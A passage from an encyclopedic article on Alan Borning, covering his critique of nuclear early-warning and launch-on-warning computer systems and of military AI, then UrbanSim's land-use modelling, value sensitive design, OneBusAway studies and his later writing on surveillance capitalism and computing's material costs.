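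A false alarm would be more dangerous in a crisis because each side watches the other. If one country saw the other's bombers preparing in response to a false alarm, it might raise its own alert level, which would seem to confirm the alarm. The Pentagon saw no noticeable Soviet reaction in June 1980, but an assistant secretary of defense said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked about the danger of escalating alerts.

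Unrelated events can also look like a pattern, as in an example Borning took from Paul Bracken's book on nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were fewer than reported and were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

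Borning wrote that a nuclear war caused by an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk", at least compared with other dangers. The most significant risk seemed to come from a combination of events, such as international crises, mutually reinforcing alerts, bad design, computer failure and human error. The 1985 reprint had said "not a significant risk", and Borning used that wording again in the shorter *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that he wrote for the book *Breakthrough*.

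Borning thought that NORAD could improve its systems substantially with existing methods, starting with its computers, which were designed in the 1960s. But he argued that these improvements could never ensure that the systems would always work. He saw the threat as political and concluded that "it is in the political, human realm that solutions must be sought".

Borning argued that there was considerable doubt that the computer systems could be reliable enough, and that the stakes made this doubt unacceptable. He did not try to prove that a catastrophic failure would happen or to estimate its probability. Charles Zraket, an executive at the defence research organisation MITRE who supported more elaborate nuclear plans, argued that deterrence was reliable only if the United States could retaliate selectively and end a nuclear war quickly. That would require command systems that kept working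 after an attack, which Borning thought nobody could count on.

### Launch-on-warning

Launch-on-warning means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. It appealed to planners because missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. The reported accuracy was 1,300 metres for the older American Titan II and 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III. If a country launched on warning, the incoming warheads would hit empty silos.

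Opponents had attacked the idea before Borning's seminar began. Schaefer (1981) did so in *‘Launch On Warning’* after the NORAD errors. The case for it that Borning examined most closely came from the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 1979 proposed a limited system for use if American submarines became vulnerable. If satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles and arm them in flight by coded command. National leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way, because the rest would already be decided.

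Garwin argued that this need not be more prone to accidental launch than the existing system. He calculated that even if 1,000 random signals a minute reached the missiles, the chance of one matching the secret code was so small that accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. If the sensors were wrong, the missiles would still be unarmed and most of the force would still be in its silos.

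Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but found it misleading, because a random signal matching the code was only one of many things that could go wrong. Garwin's system would rely on satellites alone, although the United States then required a second kind of sensor. Launching the missiles unarmed would not remove the danger either, since the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might retaliate.

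Some planners expected to activate launch-on-warning only during a crisis. Borning saw this as an admission that they didn't fully trust the warning system, and pointed out that they would be relying on it when caution mattered most. In the Computers and People reprint he had called the strategy "foolhardy", since computers were no better at such decisions than the programmers who wrote their software.

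The United States never formally declared launch-on-warning its preferred response, but it kept the option. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command defended this, arguing that an enemy could never be sure the United States would wait. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that in practice American forces already relied heavily on launch-on-warning. He suggested a long-term goal of not retaliating for 24 hours after an attack. Borning thought this would make a crisis much more stable, if the command system could survive that long.

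### Missile defence and military AI

In 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system for destroying Soviet missiles in flight. A study for the Defense Department estimated that the system would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. To hit missiles while their engines were still burning, the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, too soon for national leaders to make a decision. Borning called it the most extreme example so far of an untestable system. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* quoted his testing argument alongside an official estimate that adequate testing would take fifty million debugging runs.

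A second Defense Department panel agreed that software was the main problem and recommended loosely connected battle stations instead of a tightly coordinated system. Borning, drawing on the software engineer David Parnas, replied that each station would still have to do everything the whole system did. The stations would also affect one another. For example, destroying a warhead could create noise that confused another station's sensors.

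If the system failed during an attack, the missiles would get through. If a false alarm activated it, the other side might mistake some of the system's weapons for an attack, or the activation might set off further alerts. The programme's director suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis, which Borning called the worst possible time for an accident.

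The Strategic Computing Initiative, also from 1983, was a five-year, $600 million plan by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to develop military computing and artificial intelligence. Its planned applications were a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles. AI systems of the time often worked from rules written by experts. Borning expected a battle-management system to give useful answers only in situations the experts had anticipated, so its rules had the same problem as any other specification. He added that computers, including AI systems, lacked common sense and typically gave no sign when a situation was beyond them. He warned that, in the longer term, fast computers and AI might lead to battles, including nuclear ones, that computers would largely have to control.

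DARPA's director had answered CPSR's criticisms of the programme in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Mark Stefik of PARC had published a more favourable assessment in *Communications of the ACM*. According to Finn and DuPont, supporters hoped the money would change computer science research for generations. That hope was a reason to fund AI research, but it did not address the objection to using AI where a mistake could be catastrophic.

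Borning's demand for testing in actual use still applies to today's AI systems, although they learn from data rather than following the expert-written rules he described. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wanted AI kept out of nuclear command systems altogether because engineers could not establish that it was trustworthy. She also wanted to use as little software as possible where simpler hardware would do.

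### Later evidence

Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced similar false alerts. A Soviet system had produced one on 26 September 1983, but the incident became public only in the 1990s. Soviet satellites indicated a handful of American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds apparently caused the error, which was much like the false alert caused by the rising moon. The alarm came during the kind of tension Borning had worried about, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

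Petrov later said he doubted the warning partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed it. Garwin's system would not have launched in response to so few missiles, but it would have skipped the radar check. The incident supports Borning's concern about unforeseen events. It also shows that a person could still catch an error in a tense period.

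There has been no accidental nuclear war in the nearly 40 years since the article. This is some evidence against a high risk, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. The chance of getting through 40 years without such a war would be about one in eight if the risk were 5 percent a year, and about two in three if it were 1 percent. The record also provides little evidence of how warning systems would perform during a severe crisis, since there have been few.

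Leveson credited the absence of disaster mostly to very conservative engineering. That fits the simple mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation, but it fits the 1980 alerts less well, because the messages had no error checks and officers caught the mistake by comparing information from different centres. Leveson agreed with Borning about specifications. She cited the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though its legs and software each met their requirements. The software registered signals from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

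The practical part of Borning's case against proofs is out of date. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They found and fixed bugs in the process. The proof rules out memory errors, such as writing data past the end of the space set aside for it, as long as the hardware and the few unverified parts work as expected. AI models now also write machine-checkable proofs about real software.

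Proofs like these can remove whole classes of programming errors from real software, and a warning system would benefit from them. But Borning's point about specifications still holds. People can state the requirement "no memory errors" precisely without foreseeing everything that might happen in the world. "Report an attack only when there is one" is much harder to specify, and a program free of memory errors could still report the moon as a missile attack.

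Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. Even with a human in control, there may be little time to think. The Future of Life Institute estimates that a president deciding whether to launch on warning would have perhaps 10 minutes.

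## UrbanSim, value sensitive design and later public work

In the late 1990s Borning began working on software to help with public decisions about where a region should put its roads, railways and homes. He dates his first grant for this work, shared with Marina Alberti and Paul Waddell, to October 1998. Waddell, an urban planner at the University of Washington, led the project that became UrbanSim, a simulation of how a metropolitan area might develop over 20 to 30 years under different policies.

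Such forecasts are hard partly because transport and land use affect each other. Borning's lecture slides, *The UrbanSim Project*, give the example of car use and car-oriented development, which reinforce each other. A new freeway makes distant land easier to reach, so developers build houses there, and the people who move in then fill the freeway. A traffic forecast that assumes homes and jobs will stay where they are leaves out this added traffic.

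### How UrbanSim works

A planning agency first gives UrbanSim data on the region for a starting year, including its households, jobs, buildings, land prices and zoning rules. It also supplies a forecast of total population and employment, because UrbanSim predicts where growth will go, not how much there will be. Finally, the agency describes a scenario, a package of policies and investments such as a new rail line combined with a limit on building outside the city.

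Several models then run for each simulated year. One adds or removes households and jobs to match the forecast totals. Another selects the households and employers that will move that year, and location models find places for them. A developer model simulates what developers build and where, within the zoning rules, and a price model updates property values. The cycle repeats for up to 30 simulated years and, according to Berkeley Science Review's *The UrbanSim City* (2013), can involve millions of simulated households, businesses and developers.

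UrbanSim passes the locations of homes and jobs to a travel model, usually one the agency already has. The travel model estimates trips and congestion, then returns new travel times, which affect where people and businesses locate in later years. Travel models are slow, so agencies often run them only every few simulated years.

To choose a home for a household, the location model gives each available home a score, V, by multiplying features such as price and travel time by weights and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that economists call multinomial logit. With n homes to choose from, the chance of choosing home i is:

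P(i) = e^V(i) / (e^V(1) + e^V(2) + … + e^V(n))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the score is V = −0.2 × rent − 0.05 × commute, with rent in thousands of dollars a year and the commute in minutes. These weights are invented for the example, while planners estimate real ones from data on where households live. With three homes available, the results are:

| Home | Rent ($1,000 a year) | Commute (minutes) | Score | Chance |
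|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | −5 | 42% |
| B | 15 | 40 | −5 | 42% |
| C | 15 | 60 | −6 | 16% |

If a new rail line cuts the commute from C to 40 minutes, C's score rises to −5 and each home has a one in three chance of being chosen. More households will choose homes like C, so prices there will tend to rise, which cancels some of the advantage in later years.

The model picks a home at random using these probabilities, so two runs of the same scenario give slightly different cities. It chooses locations for employers in a similar way, with weights for features that matter to them, such as access to workers.

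### Testing the forecasts

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes a test of UrbanSim in Eugene and Springfield, two neighbouring cities in Oregon. The UrbanSim team started the model with data from 1980, ran it to 1994 and compared the simulated jobs with the real ones on a grid of cells 150 metres square. The correlation was 0.917, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team compared jobs over a radius of one cell, which reduces the penalty for placing jobs in a cell next to the right one.

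A forecast of no change might also have correlated well, because most places with many jobs in 1980 probably still had many in 1994. This makes the figure less impressive. Planners mainly want to know whether a model predicts the changes correctly, which is harder.

The team also ran sensitivity analyses, which show how much the results depend on particular inputs. In 2007 Hana Ševčíková, Adrian Raftery and Waddell went further with Bayesian melding. They ran UrbanSim many times with different plausible inputs, compared the runs with data from a later year, and gave more weight to the runs that fitted better. The weighted runs gave a range for each forecast. When they tried this on household numbers in Eugene and Springfield, the ranges were about as wide as they should have been. Repeating the model with fixed inputs gave ranges that were too narrow, because it accounted for the model's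 random choices but not for uncertainty about the inputs.

This helps with errors that past data can reveal, but it can't account for a change that nobody put into the model, such as a sudden shift to working from home.

### Value sensitive design

Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, planners would still have to choose which results to look at, because residents may care most about different things, such as open countryside or house prices. Borning worked on this problem with Batya Friedman, who had been developing value sensitive design since the 1990s, and the psychologist Peter Kahn. Friedman and Kahn joined him at Washington in 1999.

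In value sensitive design, values are whatever people consider important in life. Designers are meant to consider these values from the start of a project, along with everyone the technology affects. This includes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using either. For example, doctors and insurers use a medical records system, while patients may never use it even though their privacy depends on it.

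Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues tested whether a large screen showing a live view of a plaza could replace an office window. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people walking through the plaza, who didn't know they were on screen, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and found that more women than men were concerned about their privacy. They would have missed this if they had studied only the office workers.

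Friedman and colleagues divide value sensitive design into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who is affected, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through surveys, interviews, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they study how a technology helps or hinders a value, or design a technology to support that value.

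Designers go back and forth between the three. In a project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers, Friedman, Edward Felten and others first set out five conditions for informed consent. They found that browsers did not meet these conditions and built new cookie controls for the Mozilla browser. When they tested the controls with users, they realised that people who are constantly asked for consent stop reading the requests. So they added a sixth condition, that asking for consent should distract people as little as possible.

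### Whose values UrbanSim supports

For UrbanSim's conceptual investigation, Borning, Friedman and Kahn separated the values they would deliberately build into the system from those on which stakeholders differed. They chose to build in three:

- fairness, especially freedom from bias towards any group, policy or way of travelling
- accountability, so that people could check the model and decide how far to trust it
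- democracy, meaning support for public debate about planning

Stakeholders' own values included affordable housing, property rights, short commutes, room for business to expand, open space and minimal government intervention. The team decided that UrbanSim should not favour any of these in advance, and should let people compare scenarios by the values they cared about.

This decision affected the software's design. Some residents wanted walkable neighbourhoods, and because walking trips are short, UrbanSim needs a much finer map to simulate them than to simulate car trips. If it could represent only driving, a plan for better pavements would appear to have no effect. The programmers also stored results in a database so that they could add new measures without rewriting the models.

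To make itself accountable, the team published its source code, bug reports and plans. It ran a set of tests on every new version of the software. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red if a test failed, and people could see a copy of the light on the web.

The public would see the results as indicators, variables that each summarize one aspect of a simulated future. Examples are the acres of rural land built on each year, how segregated poor households are from others, and the split of trips between cars and public transport. The team grouped the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings in a web interface. It drew on empirical work, including research on people's environmental values and lists of indicators that communities had compiled on their own, and then tested the interface with users.

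Choosing indicators is a judgment about values. People can't use UrbanSim to compare scenarios on something that has no indicator, and some concerns, such as a neighbourhood's sense of community, are hard to measure. Borning, Friedman, Janet Davis and Peyina Lin addressed part of this problem in a 2005 design that kept the technical description of each indicator separate from opinions about it. Outside organisations could present the indicators they thought most important and argue for them openly, although organisations with more staff and money were still better able to take part.

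### Criticism and Borning's answer

Friedman, Kahn and Borning had claimed that people everywhere share some values, though not all, even if they practise them differently. They presented this as a finding from psychology and anthropology. Their example was Inuit families, who had conventions for protecting privacy even in an igloo without separate rooms. They also published a list of 13 values for designers to consider, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness, and warned that it was incomplete.

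Critics questioned both the claim and the list. In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that designers who start from a ready-made list of values may overlook those that people express in their own lives. In 2010 Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that knowing what stakeholders value does not settle what is right, so designers also need an ethical theory to decide between those values.

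Borning accepted much of the first criticism, although it was aimed at work he had co-written. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) wrote that the theory "overclaims in a number of key respects". They recommended that value sensitive design take no official position on whether values are universal, leaving researchers to defend their own view in each project. They said that anyone who publishes a list of values should explain whose outlook it reflects. They also wanted publications to include more of participants' own words, and researchers to be open about their background and values.

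These changes let people who disagree about universal values use the same method. They leave Manders-Huits's objection unanswered and may make it harder to answer. Suppose the office workers want the live view and don't care about the privacy of people in the plaza. A designer who leaves open whether privacy is a universal value can't overrule them on the ground that it is, and has to find another reason.

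The Value Sensitive Design Lab at Washington now distinguishes designers' own values from those a technology explicitly supports and those of its stakeholders. Lab members also state some of their own values on the lab's profile page, *The Lab*, where Borning lists honesty, humility, and preserving and protecting the natural world.

Value sensitive design has still not settled whose views count. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) includes power and how to evaluate the method among the unresolved problems. Designers can identify every affected group and still follow the wishes of whoever is paying them.

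### OneBusAway and the Living Voters Guide

OneBusAway gives bus riders real-time arrival information. Brian Ferris, a doctoral student whom Borning co-advised, started it because he was frustrated with the tools available in Seattle. The local agency had tracked its buses since the late 1990s, but riders could not look up arrivals by the number posted at their stop. OneBusAway let them do this on the web, by text message or by phone.

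*OneBusAway* (Ferris, Watkins and Borning, 2010) reports an August 2009 survey of 488 OneBusAway users. Because of OneBusAway, 92 percent were more satisfied with public transport, 91 percent said they spent less time waiting, and 21 percent felt safer. Respondents also reported making more trips, especially non-commuting trips.

Most surprisingly, 78 percent of respondents said they had become more likely to walk to a different stop. The team sent a second survey to 193 of the respondents, and the 139 who replied estimated that they walked 6.9 more blocks a week on average. However, 26 percent sometimes took a bus for a short trip they would previously have walked.

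All these figures were self-reported, and the study had no control group. The team recruited respondents through OneBusAway's website, its Twitter feed and local blogs, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Men made up 70 percent of respondents, compared with 46 percent of riders in an earlier survey by the agency.

Watkins, Ferris and colleagues (2011), in *Where Is My Bus?*, measured waiting times directly. Riders without live information overestimated their waits, while those with it judged theirs about correctly and waited almost 2 minutes less. But the riders with live information had chosen to use it, and people who do so may already be better at timing their arrival.

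Brakewood, Barbeau and Watkins (2014) dealt with this problem in *An experiment evaluating the impacts of real-time transit information on bus riders*. They gave OneBusAway to one group of riders in Tampa, Florida, for three months and withheld it from another. The first group's self-reported usual waits fell by nearly 2 minutes more than the control group's, and these riders became less anxious and frustrated. They did not make significantly more bus trips. Most riders in Tampa had no other way to travel, so this doesn't rule out an increase in cities where more people can choose between a bus and a car. There is therefore good evidence that OneBusAway makes waiting shorter and less unpleasant, but much weaker evidence that it gets people out of their cars.

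Borning also worked on software for public debate. The Living Voters Guide, which ran during Washington State's 2010 election, used ConsiderIt, a program Travis Kriplean developed with Borning and others. Voters wrote points for and against nine ballot measures and could add other people's points to their own lists. Kriplean, Borning and their colleagues found that users often listed points on both sides and sometimes adopted points from people who disagreed with them. This showed that people who chose to visit the site would use it as intended, but not that it changed how they voted.

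### Public positions since 2016

After he retired, Borning turned to the economic system behind the technology. *Solutions for Environment, Economy, and Democracy (SEED)* (Bennett, Borning and Gruen, 2018) treated dependence on fossil fuels, unrealistic demands for growth, inequality and corporate power as connected problems. The project aimed to build a network of scholars, activists and others working on them.

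Computing contributes to these problems through the metals, water and energy it uses and the waste it produces. In *What Pushes Back from Considering Materiality in IT*, Borning, Friedman and Gruen (2018) asked why people in the field give this so little attention. One reason is that computer scientists are trained to ignore physical details so that their results apply to any machine. Another is that the word "cloud" suggests something weightless, and diagrams usually show it as a blob with no servers or cables inside. Free services also hide the use of resources, since nobody pays for each search or stored email.

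Borning and his co-authors later suggested that proposals for new technology state the materials and energy it would need and include a plan for disposing of it. They also favoured taxes or fees that would make prices reflect these costs. They acknowledged that making the damage visible would achieve little without larger economic and political changes.

Borning also wrote about free services in his work on what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting detailed personal information to target advertising and influence behaviour. Landwehr, Borning and Wulf warned that, if left unchecked, it would very likely undermine liberal democracy. They proposed stronger rules on privacy and consent, and a requirement that rival services work with one another, so that people could leave one and still keep in touch with everyone on it. In *Treating root causes,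 not symptoms*, a policy brief for the G20 countries, Bennett, Borning and colleagues (2021) also proposed a tax on digital advertising revenue and a rule that companies collect only the data they technically need.

Borning thought public transport was an easier place to start. In a 2019 op-ed on Seattle Transit Blog, *Surveillance Capitalism, Transit Information, and OneBusAway*, he called for a "public option" for bus information. Riders could still use Google Maps, but they would also have an app that didn't depend on advertising or venture capital. He urged Seattle's transit agencies to adopt OneBusAway as their official app and help pay for it. Among other things, the money could pay for an accessibility consultant to make sure the app worked well for blind riders.

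Some readers replied that OneBusAway's arrival times were often wrong. Borning answered that the agencies' systems produced the predictions and OneBusAway only passed them on. That was a fair defence of the software, but it also meant that a public app could be no more accurate than the data agencies gave it.

In 2019 OneBusAway became part of a new nonprofit, the Open Transit Software Foundation, and Borning joined its board. At the time, the iPhone and Android apps each depended on essentially one volunteer. In 2023 the news site GeekWire reported that OneBusAway needed an "influx of cash" to hire a dedicated developer and keep the app running.
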